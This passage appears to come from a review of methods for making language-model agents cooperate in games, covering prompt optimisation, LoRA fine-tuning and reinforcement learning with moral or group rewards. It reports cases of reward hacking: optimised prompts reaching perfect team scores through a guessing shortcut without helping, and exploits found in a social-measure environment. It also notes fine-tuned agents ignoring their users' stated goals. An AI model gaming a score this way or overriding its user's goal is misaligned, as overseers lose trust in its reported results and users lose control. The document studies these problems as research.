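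No single weight describes Opus's decisions, because a player with a fixed weight would help less as its private loss grew. Opus queried in 14.8% of decisions when the loss was only 0.05, but in 46.3% across all losses. Its written reasons suggest that it sometimes applied a safety rule, and did so more often when the conflict was large.

Fable was less generous in the full game, where it queried far less at the standard cost and never at a cost of 0.40. Unlike the scripted partner, a real one was not certain to make good use of the help.

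### A perfect score without helping

Malenfant next ran GEPA on the full game, three times per model, scoring each prompt by the agents' average payoff. With the optimised prompts, Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%. But its paid queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%, so almost no agent was helping another.

GEPA correctly maximised its score, but it did so by finding a shortcut, because the score rewarded guessing more than helping. In the standard version, the option with the highest utility is always the unsafe one, a pattern that is visible across many scored episodes but not in any single one. All three Muse prompts instructed the model to treat the top option as unsafe and take the next one down. An agent that does this can also answer its own question, so it earns 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 1.00, while an agent in a pair that query and warn each other earns 0.55.

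To confirm this, Malenfant kept the prompts fixed and changed which option was unsafe. Team success fell to 12.5% when the unsafe option was unrelated to utility, and to zero when it was always the lowest-utility option. In the second case, the agents stayed safe but took the second-best option when the best was also safe, which counts as a failure. Without the optimised prompts, Muse succeeded in 89.1% of episodes in the first case and 100% in the second.

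The 22.2% starting point probably understates what Muse could do. Without optimisation, Muse queried 51.1% of the time in the standard version and about 86% in the other two. Agents don't know where the danger is when they decide whether to query, so some other difference between the tests must be responsible. Formatting is probably part of it, since only 44.4% of Muse's outputs were valid in the first test, compared with about 86% in the others. The low starting point makes the gain from GEPA look larger than it was, but doesn't affect the collapse.

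GEPA found the shortcut only some of the time. Opus reached 100% team success with each of its three prompts, but it queried every time with one and almost never with the other two, so team success alone did not show which prompts made the agents cooperate. When the danger moved, team success stayed at 100% with the querying prompt but fell to 12.5% and then zero with the other two, as it had with Muse's prompts. Among the open models, OLMo3.1-32B reached 91.1% by querying almost every time, and Qwen3.6-27B reached 77.1% without querying at all.

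### Rewarding the difference that help makes

Malenfant's own optimiser, CREDIT, still uses GEPA to propose prompts but changes what they are scored on. For each training episode, it creates four versions that look identical to the agents and differ only in which options are unsafe. A rule based on visible utilities can't succeed in all four. CREDIT then replays the episode with and without the query and calculates

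value of the query = group score with the query − best group score without it.

An agent gets credit only if it queries in all four versions and every query has a positive value. The credit equals the smallest of the four values, so a lucky result in one version can't make up for a useless query in another.

The search first optimises the decision to query, while the note and its use are guaranteed to be correct. It then optimises the writing of the note, followed by the use of a warning. The last stage removes these guarantees and scores complete episodes.

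The three success figures in the table are for danger in the top option, danger unrelated to utility, and danger in the bottom option. The query figures are for the first case only. All figures are percentages averaged over three prompts.

| Model | GEPA queries | GEPA team success | CREDIT queries | CREDIT team success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 0.3 | 100 / 12.5 / 0 | 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
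| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.9 | 100 / 41.7 / 33.3 | 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9 | 15.6 / 15.4 / 16.9 | 66.7 | 29.2 / 52.6 / 66.1 |
| OLMo-7B | 23.7 | 2.9 / 29.9 / 48.4 | 99.0 | 42.2 / 54.2 / 52.1 |
| Gemma 4B | 70.8 | 15.1 / 20.6 / 24.5 | 92.4 | 26.0 / 40.6 / 47.9 |

CREDIT increased querying in every model and removed the shortcut in the two strongest. The small models often failed later in the chain. OLMo-7B passed on what it learned with about 99% accuracy, but its teams succeeded only about half the time because agents often misused correct warnings.

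The credit formula itself contributed little to CREDIT's success. In all three Opus runs, every validation episode earned zero credit in the final stage. If both agents query, the group score is 0.55. If one answers its own question instead, the score is 0.20 when the uninformed partner chooses wrongly and 0.775 when it guesses right. In the worst case, the query is therefore worth 0.55 − 0.775 = −0.225, which CREDIT counts as zero. The search stopped anyway, because a prompt could reach the required score without any credit. For both Opus and Muse, the only accepted revisions came in the first stage, which compares the worst outcomes of querying and answering. CREDIT also showed the model that rewrites the prompts what would have happened under each action, while GEPA showed it only scores and censored records. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of rewarding causal contribution.

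All three Muse prompts also tell the model to query every time, regardless of the case. When the bottom option is the unsafe one, the obvious choice is already safe and a warning changes nothing, so two agents who answered their own questions would earn 1.00 each, while agents following the CREDIT prompts earn 0.55. Opus's queries improved the group score in 100% of cases in the standard version, 25% when danger was unrelated to utility, and 0% when the bottom option was the unsafe one. An agent that always queries would also lose 0.10 an episode to a partner that accepts warnings but never spends points on one.

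### Private utility and social welfare

Malenfant also ran both optimisers on other games with two small models, once to maximise the player's own payoff and once for a social objective. Four games appear under both objectives. The table shows how often the models did what Malenfant counts as cooperative in each game, such as contributing exactly enough to reach a threshold.

| Model and game | Before | GEPA, own payoff | GEPA, social objective |
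|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, common-pool resource | 0% | 89.6% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, stag hunt | 83.3% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B, threshold public goods | 0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trust game | 12.8% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMo-7B, common-pool resource | 1.8% | 20.3% | 24.2% |
| OLMo-7B, stag hunt | 55.2% | 97.7% | 100% |
| OLMo-7B, threshold public goods | 0% | 35.4% | 30.5% |
| OLMo-7B, trust game | 42.2% | 25.0% | 100% |

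Searching for prompts that raise a player's own payoff usually produced about as much cooperation as searching for prompts that raise a social score. In a stag hunt, a player whose partner cooperates also does better by cooperating, so a search based on private payoff can find cooperative prompts. None of the games was a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the two objectives are best served by opposite actions.

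The trust game is the one clear exception, and only for OLMo. But under the social objective, the supposedly cooperative behaviour in that game reached 100% while social welfare fell from 95.8% to 60.1% of its maximum for OLMo and from 93.5% to 60.1% for Qwen. A measure of cooperative behaviour can therefore be as misleading as a group score.

### Social measures for models that write programs

A richer report of what happened might help a search more than a better single score. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both at their maximum thinking budget. Each model wrote a program to control a player, and ten copies of the program played together. The model saw the results and revised its program three times. In one condition, it saw only the average reward per player. In the other, it also saw measures of efficiency (total reward per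 step), equality, sustainability (how late in the game players were still earning) and peace. In both conditions, the model was told to maximise reward per player.

The measures had the largest effect in Cleanup, where players earn 1 point per apple but apples regrow only if someone gives up points to clean the river. Gemini's efficiency rose from 1.79 to 2.75 and its equality score from 0.13 to 0.54, where 1 means everyone earned the same. Claude's efficiency rose from 1.14 to 1.37. In Gathering, where players share apples or attack each other, the measures barely changed efficiency. Each condition had only three runs, and Gemini's ranges in Cleanup overlap.

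Gallego's explanation is that the same low reward can have opposite causes. If too few players clean, the apples run out and sustainability falls. If too many clean, they give up reward while others harvest, so equality falls. The model can't tell from the average reward which mistake it made. The programs it wrote fit this explanation. With the extra measures, its code assigned more cleaners as pollution rose, while with reward alone, its code allowed only four of the ten players ever to clean.

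Given only the reward, GEPA reached an efficiency of 0.77 in Cleanup with an equality score of −1.75. Gallego interprets the equality score as free-riding, but it could equally reflect an uneven division of labour, since all ten players ran the same program. Maximising the average reward of ten copies is the same as maximising the group's total, so the model never had to choose between its own gain and the common good. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about willingness to cooperate.

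Social measures can also be manipulated. When Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for exploits, it found five, including programs that moved a player straight onto apples or erased the pollution without cleaning. These attacks multiplied reward by up to 59 and also improved the measured social outcomes. Gallego found no such cheating in the ordinary runs.

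## Fine-tuning on examples of cooperative reasoning

A prompt affects a model only while it is in the model's context. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the new behaviour should persist without instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate chosen examples, each consisting of a prompt and a desired response. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the response, the training program computes the probability the model gave it based on the preceding text. It then adjusts the weights to raise these probabilities. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(probability) over the response tokens.

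Adjusting every weight in a large model is expensive, so researchers often train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each original weight matrix *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*) · *BA*,

where α sets the strength of the change and the rank *r* sets how thin the matrices are. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, *B* and *A* together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many.

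The examples can show only cooperative choices, or they can include the reasoning behind each choice. Training on choices alone may teach a model to cooperate whatever the payoffs are. Including good reasoning could in principle also teach it when to defect, but the model may learn only the vocabulary and the usual conclusion. Imitation does not by itself favour cooperation. Liu and colleagues found that most of the extra harm from long histories was already present after ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

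### An adapter trained to look ahead

In *The Memory Curse*, models that kept cooperating despite a long record used more forward-looking language than models that stopped. To test whether this reasoning helps sustain cooperation, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter for Mistral-7B, a small 2023 model without built-in reasoning that had lost cooperation in all four of their games. They do not present the adapter as a practical remedy.

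The training texts were reasoning traces that six models had written while playing the three-player public goods game. The researchers selected them in four steps:

1. They kept traces containing words such as "future", "long-term" and "mutual benefit", which removed about 28%.
2. They sampled 12,000 of these and had Llama-3.3-70B score each from 0 to 10. Traces needed at least 9 for looking ahead, 9 for coherence and 7 for referring to the specific history, and 5,124 passed.
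3. They counted words again and dropped traces in which forward-looking words did not outnumber words such as "risk", "exploit" and "retaliate". This left 4,285.
4. They kept at most three traces with the same first 50 characters, so that the model wouldn't just learn stock openings. Of the remaining 1,843 traces, 1,751 went into training and 92 into validation.

None of these steps looked at whether the trace ended in cooperation.

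The loss for a batch of *B* traces was

(1/*B*) Σ *wᵢ* · (average cross-entropy per token in trace *i*),

where *wᵢ* is the forward-looking score times the specificity score, divided by 100. Averaging within each trace stops long ones from dominating. The weights probably made little difference, because after the filtering they could range only from 0.63 to 1.

The table gives cooperation rates in percent when copies of the model played each other and wrote out their reasoning. The last column gives the original model's rate when it was told to output only its action.

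| Game | Original, 2 rounds visible | Adapter, 2 rounds | Original, 80 rounds | Adapter, 80 rounds | Original without reasoning, 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods (training game) | 74.9 | 99.9 | 50.3 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 96.9 | 100 | 85.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Trust Game | 37.8 | 92.1 | 34.8 | 100 | 44.9 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 25.2 | 71.0 | 16.6 | 95.9 | 18.1 |

With 80 rounds visible, the gains ranged from 14.7 points in the prisoner's dilemma to 79.3 in the traveler's dilemma, although the model had trained on neither game. The traveler's dilemma result is less stable than it looks, because between 12% and 25% of runs collapsed into low claims with 5, 20 or 40 visible rounds.

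The adapter also raised cooperation when only two rounds were visible, so it did more than counteract the effect of a long history. Switching reasoning off would have worked just as well in two of the games, but it helped little in two others. With the adapter, the model cooperates in all four and still reasons.

The researchers also checked for damage to other abilities. Accuracy rose from 33.0% to 35.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and fell from 48.9% to 48.2% on TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge. On two coding tests, it fell from 34.2% to 33.8% (MBPP) and from 2.4% to 1.8% (HumanEval, where the drop amounts to one problem out of 164). These results show no sign of broad damage, but the model already failed about two thirds of the mathematics problems, so it had little reasoning ability to lose. A strong reasoning model would be a much more demanding test.

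### Learning to look ahead or learning to cooperate

Although the researchers never filtered the traces by action, 98% of those selected ended in cooperation, so the model saw only about 35 examples of defection among 1,751. It may have learned only to cooperate and to justify cooperating in forward-looking language.

The researchers reply that the adapter worked even where the cooperative action had a different label. Cooperating is action A0 in the public goods game but A3 in the traveler's dilemma, where A0 is the lowest and least cooperative claim. A model that had memorised "A0" would have made the lowest claim, but the model with the adapter chose A3 95.9% of the time.

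They make the same argument about the prisoner's dilemma, writing that its labels, "Option A/B", never appeared in training. But the prompts in their appendix use A0 for cooperation in both that game and the Trust Game. So only the traveler's dilemma rules out a memorised label.

Even there, the model might have learned to choose the option that is best for everyone without weighing the future. Lowering the chance of another round from 99% to, say, 10% could separate the two explanations. In the prisoner's dilemma, a forward-looking selfish player would then defect, while a habitual cooperator would still cooperate. Another useful control would be an adapter trained on equally cooperative traces that never mention the future. *The Memory Curse* reports neither test and states that its selection "reduces, but does not eliminate" the problem.

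They also report no test against defectors. Every partner was a copy with the same adapter, so in three of the games the model hardly ever had a defection to punish. If it does cooperate unconditionally, a constant defector could exploit it in every round. The word filter may have increased that risk, since reasoning that justifies withdrawing cooperation would naturally include words like "exploit" and "retaliate".

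### Calculating the right answer first

Researchers can also build training examples from a stated preference, by calculating the best choice under it and writing out the steps, rather than selecting texts by their vocabulary. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) used this method to fine-tune GPT-4o, a 2024 model without built-in reasoning. They produced a "rational" agent that bases its choices only on its own payoff and a "moral" agent that also takes into account what would happen if the other player acted as it does.

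Both agents trained only on a sequential prisoner's dilemma, where one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding. An agent is equally likely to have either role, so its strategy consists of three choices: what to do when moving first, after the partner cooperates, and after the partner defects. The rational agent maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs about the partner. The moral agent maximises

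(1 − κ) × (expected own payoff given its beliefs) + κ × (expected own payoff if the partner used the same strategy),

with κ set to 0.5. The second term turns "what if everybody does that?" into a number. Unlike a welfare weight, it never counts the partner's payoff. It counts what the player itself would earn in a world of identical players.

Each agent had 400 training examples with randomly drawn payoffs. The calculations assumed that the partner would cooperate as often as people had in an earlier experiment: 33% of the time when moving first, 28% after cooperation and 11% after defection. In one example for the rational agent, mutual cooperation pays 81 points each and mutual defection 38, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator 34. As second mover, the agent earns more by defecting in both cases. As first mover, it compares

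cooperate: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16

defect: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72

and should cooperate. The example response sets out these steps and ends with the three choices.

With many payoffs, a selfish player, an altruist and a player who dislikes inequality would all make the same choices, so these examples can't teach a model which preference to adopt. Lu and colleagues therefore built 80% of the training set from payoffs where the intended preference leads to a different choice than the alternatives.

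### What the fine-tuned agents chose

Lu and colleagues tested the agents on the sequential prisoner's dilemma and two games that were not in the training data. In their trust game, one player decides whether to invest, and the other either returns part of the enlarged sum or keeps everything. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes an equal or unequal split, and if the other player rejects the proposal, both get very little. The figures below are percentages averaged over six sets of payoffs for each game.

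| Decision | People | GPT-4o | Rational agent | Moral agent | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: cooperate when moving first | 30 | 97 | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| Dilemma: cooperate after cooperation | 31 | 98 | 0 | 89 | 1 |
| Dilemma: cooperate after defection | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Trust: invest | 44 | 97 | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Trust: return money | 33 | 95 | 55 | 88 | 0 |
| Ultimatum: propose an equal split | 51 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
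| Ultimatum: accept an unequal split | 91 | 92 | 56 | 49 | 100 |

The largest change is in the rational agent's cooperation rate after a partner cooperates, which drops from 98% to 0%. When a prompt described GPT-4o as purely self-interested, the model still cooperated every time in that position. This comparison between prompting and fine-tuning isn't quite fair, because a 20-character limit on answers kept the prompted model from writing out calculations and the fine-tuned agents from writing out the reasoning they had learned.

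Fine-tuning the moral agent did not restore lost cooperation, because GPT-4o already cooperated almost always. Lu and colleagues did not fine-tune o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model and the one in the table whose cooperation needs restoring.

The moral agent's choices offer some evidence that a model can learn a calculation and not just a habit. In one set of payoffs, mutual cooperation gives each player 45 points and mutual defection gives each 15, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator gets 10. If the first player always defects and the second always cooperates, they average 50 points, which is better than mutual cooperation. Under the beliefs used in training, the moral formula's best strategy is therefore to defect first, defect after cooperation, and cooperate after defection. A version of the moral agent that Lu and colleagues trained without a description of its identity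 chose this strategy every time, which would be surprising from a model that had only learned to cooperate.

The main version was less consistent with these payoffs. It cooperated 90% of the time when moving first, 32% after the other player cooperated and 38% after the other player defected. When mutual cooperation paid 55 and mutual defection 20, the formula narrowly favoured defecting after the other player cooperated, but the main version always cooperated in that case and the other version did so 94% of the time. The agents seem to have learned part of the calculation.

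The training transferred less well to the other games. The rational agent, which was trained to be selfish, returned the money in the trust game more than half the time, though a selfish player should keep it. It also refused every offer of 15 points in the ultimatum game, even though refusing left it with only 10. The moral agent always proposed equal splits and refused about half of the unequal offers, whereas Lu and colleagues say a player with its preferences would propose unequal splits and accept any offer. Without fine-tuning, o4-mini fitted the selfish model better than the rational agent did.

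After training, the rational agent also cooperated every time it moved first, even when its own stated beliefs made defecting more profitable. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training set caused this, because their selection had favoured payoffs for which cooperating first was correct. This is much the same problem as the 98% in *The Memory Curse*, even though Lu and colleagues had calculated each answer.

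To summarise the choices across all three games, Lu and colleagues estimated κ, envy (the dislike of earning less than the partner) and guilt (the dislike of earning more). The training examples were based on zero envy and zero guilt.

| Parameter | People | GPT-4o | Rational agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Guilt | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| κ | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

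The moral agent's κ came close to its target of 0.5, but most of GPT-4o's measured guilt remained. The rational agent lost much of that guilt, but its κ moved away from its target of zero. Lu and colleagues point out that these numbers describe the agents' choices and may not correspond to anything the model computes.

### Cars, prices and safety tests

Lu and colleagues also tested the agents on problems unlike the training games. In one, a self-driving car must kill either its passengers or 20 pedestrians, and the agents rated from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to buy a car that saves the most lives. The rational agent averaged 87.5 when the other passenger was a coworker but only 20 when it was a family member. The moral agent averaged 67 and 66, close to the original GPT-4o's 71 and 66. The rational agent's selfish training had changed its answer to a question about family that never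 came up in its training examples.

The other problem was a market with two sellers who set prices over 300 rounds. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93. Each pair of identical agents played under two prompts, one that stressed long-run profit and one that encouraged undercutting.

| Pair of sellers | Price, long-run profit prompt | Price, undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
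| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Rational agents | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral agents | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The moral agents' low prices seem inconsistent with the formula used in their training, though Lu and colleagues regard them as consistent with that training. Sellers cooperate by keeping prices high, and the customers, who benefit from low prices, are not players in the game. A seller who asks "what would I earn if my rival charged the same?" should therefore charge more than a selfish one. Solving a single round of this market with κ at 0.5 gives a price of about 1.71, and the moral agents charged less than that under both prompts. With only three runs per condition, the differences are also uncertain.

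On four standard benchmarks, fine-tuning left factual accuracy about the same and improved scores for social bias, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and needless refusals. None of the four measures mathematics or coding, so they are weak evidence of whether the agents can still reason.

### Closer to reasoning models

Imitation may suit reasoning models less well, because they acquired their long chains of thought mainly through reinforcement learning, and training on a few hundred short examples might shorten or disrupt those chains. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) fine-tunes a small Qwen3 model on records of Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score, and improves its play by about 21%. The researchers chose a version of the model without built-in reasoning so that they could attribute any gain to their data. Because Hanabi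 involves no conflict of interest, the gain is in skill and not in willingness to cooperate.

Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this method on a true reasoning model in *You Only Align Once*. They trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model with a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off, but none of their research questions concerns that mode. The training examples came from Kimi-K2, a larger model they had prompted to analyse the situation, answer teammates' objections and argue for cooperation.

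The game is a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five, whose members debate and then vote. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Two rounds count three and five times as much, and the last counts ten times as much, so the temptation to defect is greatest when the other team can no longer retaliate.

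In scenarios that were not in the training data, teams of unmodified Qwen3-14B agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one member with the fine-tuned agent raised this to 62.2%. The rate fell to 38% when that agent could announce only its vote, so its arguments mattered. Prompting Qwen3-14B to cooperate worked less well than fine-tuning, but prompting the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same way worked better.

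Hsing and colleagues then moved the fine-tuned model, without further training, to a simulation in which 100 agents must trade sugar and spice to survive. They told every agent to be an exploiter and put itself first. Populations of the fine-tuned model completed 91.5% of their trades, compared with 21.6% for the original, and 85% of the agents avoided starvation, compared with 13%. This is a much bigger change of setting than in *The Memory Curse*. But the agents cooperated despite their prompt, so the training may have made the model less responsive to its user's goals as well as more cooperative.

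It also makes exploitation a serious concern. Hsing and colleagues kept only examples that chose cooperation whatever the opponents had done, and removed any that reasoned about retaliation. In the team game, a team that followed those examples against constant defectors would lose 150 points, twice as many as if it had defected throughout. The trading simulation doesn't test this risk, because each population contained only fine-tuned agents or only unmodified ones.

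## Rewarding moral choices or the group's total payoff

Supervised fine-tuning needs someone to write or select the right answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program scores each one with a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward is the model's own payoff in a one-shot dilemma, training should make it defect. A different reward can make cooperation the higher-scoring choice in the same game.

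For each answer, the program computes an advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline (an estimate of the reward to expect). It then changes the weights in the direction

advantage × gradient of log(probability of the answer),

so answers that beat the baseline become more probable and the rest less so. PPO, a common version, also limits how far each step can move the model. GRPO samples several attempts at the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, which can cause trouble when the attempts are players in the same game.

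### Three rewards for one dilemma

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used a repeated prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator nothing. Three of their rewards were:

- **Own payoff.**
- **Sum of payoffs**, which they call utilitarian.
- **Own payoff with a penalty** of 3 points for defecting when the partner cooperated in the previous round.

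Each cell below gives the reward for cooperating, then for defecting.

| Reward | Partner now cooperates | Partner now defects |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 |
| Sum of payoffs | 6 / 4 | 4 / 2 |
| With penalty, partner cooperated last time | 3 / 1 | 0 / −2 |
| With penalty, partner defected last time | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 |

Defecting is always one point better under the first reward. Under the sum, which sets the welfare weight to 1, cooperating is always two points better. With the penalty, cooperating is two points better after the partner has cooperated, but defecting is still one point better after the partner has defected. A model that maximises this reward round by round therefore copies its partner's last move, as tit-for-tat does. Any penalty above one point would have the same effect.

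Tennant and colleagues also tried the penalty alone, without the payoffs. They call this reward deontological because it enforces a rule regardless of the consequences. After the opponent defects, both actions score zero, so the reward favors neither.

### Training a two-billion-parameter model

The model was Gemma-2-2B, a small open model that Google released in 2024. It is not a reasoning model, and the researchers instructed it not to explain its answers and limited them to two tokens. The prompt included the payoffs and both players' last moves but called the actions "action1" and "action2", so that the model couldn't rely on training data about the prisoner's dilemma. The model lost 6 points for an invalid answer. Each model trained with PPO and a LoRA adapter for 1,000 episodes, mostly against tit-for-tat or another copy of the model that was also learning. The researchers also trained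 it against partners that moved at random, always cooperated or always defected. They repeated each experiment five times.

The model trained on its own payoff learned to defect almost every time against tit-for-tat. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found the same drift towards greedy play in several other open models. But a selfish player that looked ahead should have cooperated, because over five rounds that begin with tit-for-tat cooperating, constant defection earns 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8 points and constant cooperation earns 15. Training probably scored each move only by the payoff in that round, so later retaliation never counted against defecting.

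The summed reward produced mutual cooperation. The penalty alone almost eliminated betrayals, and during training the model came to cooperate in general, although the reward didn't require it. With a combined reward, which added the penalty to the model's own payoff, the model also stopped betraying cooperators but cooperated only about half the time. Two players that start at random and then copy each other would be expected to do the same, because they keep cooperating, keep defecting, or take turns defecting, depending on their first moves. Results against a learning partner were similar, with slightly more defection under the summed and combined rewards.

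In one experiment that comes close to a repair, Tennant and colleagues trained the model on its own payoff for 500 episodes, then on the sum or the penalty alone for another 500. The model then gave up part of its selfish strategy, and in later tests it played much like models that had trained only on the moral reward. However, it had only recently learned that selfish strategy, and in the same game. A reasoning model may defect because of a calculation that it can repeat in any game, and this experiment didn't test whether a moral reward would change that.

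The model could not reliably give a valid answer before training, so there was no earlier cooperation to restore. Training also could not be compared with prompting, because the untrained model's answers were still invalid when the researchers told it to follow a moral value.

The prompt always asked for the action that would achieve "the highest possible score in points", even when the reward was the sum or the penalty. Defecting scores highest against a partner that moves at random. A model that cooperates with such a partner has learned to override the goal in its prompt, which is a drawback if a user wants the highest score.

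### A moral rule or a favourite label

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games against a partner that moved at random, with the actions renamed "action3" and "action4". In the stag hunt, cooperating is best if the partner cooperates too. In chicken, mutual defection is the worst result for both. In Bach or Stravinsky, the players want to match but prefer different matches. In defective coordination, they also want to match, and each player's payoff is four times as high when they match on the action labelled "defect".

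The models trained on the penalty alone hardly ever defected against a cooperator in any of these games. They mostly defected after a defection, so in practice they cooperated conditionally. The models trained on the sum cooperated almost every time, whatever the payoffs or the partner's last move. The table shows how well that serves their supposed goal by giving the two players' average combined payoff when the partner cooperates half the time.

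| Game | Total if the model cooperates | Total if it defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (training game) | 5 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective coordination | 1 | 4 |

Always cooperating is at least as good as always defecting in every game but the last, so only that game can distinguish a model that maximises the total payoff from one that has just learned to cooperate. The model failed this test, and Tennant and colleagues suggest that training on a game where mutual cooperation is optimal had biased it towards cooperating regardless of its goal.

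The models may have learned something narrower than cooperation, such as which label to choose. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two training labels, the selfish models appeared moral and the moral models appeared worse, because they kept choosing the labels they had learned. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect, even with new labels. In the new labels, as in the old ones, cooperation had the lower number, so a model could pass most of the tests by preferring the lower number. When the prompt described a shared flat that needed cleaning and gave no numerical payoffs, choices moved closer to random but still leaned in the trained direction.

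*MoralReason* (2025) makes the related criticism that the training and test games were too alike to prove that the model had generalised. It also objects that rewarding only the final choice ignores the reasoning behind it, and proposes rewarding the reasoning instead.

### Moral rewards for larger models

In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) applied both kinds of reward to Gemma-2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters and to Llama-3.1-8B. All three models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model. Each played against tit-for-tat. One version received its game payoff plus a reward for moral actions. Another received its payoff plus a score from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged the quality of its written moral reasoning and whether its action matched that reasoning.

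The 27-billion-parameter model already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds, so the action reward took effect in fewer than one attempt in 200. The experiment is therefore a weak test of restoring cooperation, as was fine-tuning GPT-4o, because both models had little cooperation to regain. Scoring the reasoning gave a signal on every attempt, but Singh warns that a model can learn the phrases a judge scores highly without changing what it does. The risk seems greatest in very small models. In the two-billion-parameter Gemma, the judge's scores barely varied, so the model had almost nothing to learn from.

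Both moral rewards also made the largest model less accurate on ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement. Its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 66.5%. Singh checked that the model was still giving valid answers, so its judgements had changed. The 9-billion-parameter model showed no such drop.

Changing one player's reward can help lead a selfish partner to cooperate. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) changes one player's payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation gives that player the highest payoff. Every run then reached mutual cooperation, although the partner kept its original payoffs. But the player with the new payoffs was also learning to influence how its partner learned, so the new payoffs alone may not have been enough.

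### One reward for a whole organisation

Summed rewards are a natural choice for agents that work for the same employer. In *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), a chief executive agent hires up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. All of them run on the same 120-billion-parameter model, which writes out its thinking before acting. The researchers trained it on 147 kinds of task, including software projects, trading and mathematical proofs.

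This training method adds up all the rewards an organisation's agents earn and compares the total with those of other organisations attempting the same task, in groups of 16 attempts. Every token its agents wrote then receives the same advantage. An idle agent in a successful team gets as much credit as the agent that solved the problem, but over many attempts, useful behaviour should appear more often in the successful teams. A time limit makes it worthwhile to divide the work.

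Even with this crude form of credit, the trained model usually did better in a team than alone. With eight specialists, it scored 39.0% on a set of difficult olympiad proofs, compared with 23.8% alone, and teams beat the single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Much of the advantage came from extra computation, since a single agent allowed to write as much as the team achieved about four fifths of the gain. But another model built on the same base, Nemotron 3 Super, did worse in the same organisation on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, so the training probably improved teamwork too. The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague also rose from 10% to almost 60%.

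None of this required agents to be willing to give up some of their own reward to cooperate. When every agent receives the team's total, helping a colleague raises the helper's own reward, so even a completely selfish agent would help. During training, Zarov and colleagues tested the model on games it had not trained on to see how it behaves when interests conflict.

| Stage of training | Average contribution to a public good |
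|---|---|
| Step 50 | about 50% |
| Step 100 | 81% |
| Step 150 | 31% |
| Steps 186–200 | 50–53% |

The model finished about where it was at step 50, so the training had no lasting benefit in this game. Testing only at step 100 would have made the training look successful. Later versions still gave generously at first, but from step 150 on, nobody contributed in the final round in 71% of runs, compared with 23% at step 100. When agents could punish free riders, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training, even in versions that gave little without punishment.

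In a stag hunt with eight agents, at least six had to choose the stag for the hunt to succeed, while choosing the hare gave a smaller guaranteed payoff. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%. More agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff in their reasoning, but selfish language didn't become more common. Their reasoning also grew from about 700 to 1,100 words per agent, another case in which longer reasoning accompanied less cooperation. Reinforcement learning on many tasks could have caused these changes without the shared reward, and the experiment has no comparison model to separate their effects.

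A third game put the agents in two rival teams. The share of tokens they spent against the other team fell from 56% to 10–12% by the end. But they kept most of the tokens this freed up or gave them to their own team, and the pool that benefited everyone never received more than 1%.

### When the compared attempts are rivals

A designer who chooses the right reward can still train the wrong behaviour, because the baseline can cancel the reward. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, proved how this happens with GRPO. Suppose that a model produces *K* attempts, with rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₖ. GRPO gives each attempt the advantage

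own reward − average reward of the group,

which equals

((*K* − 1)/*K*) × (own reward − average reward of the other attempts).

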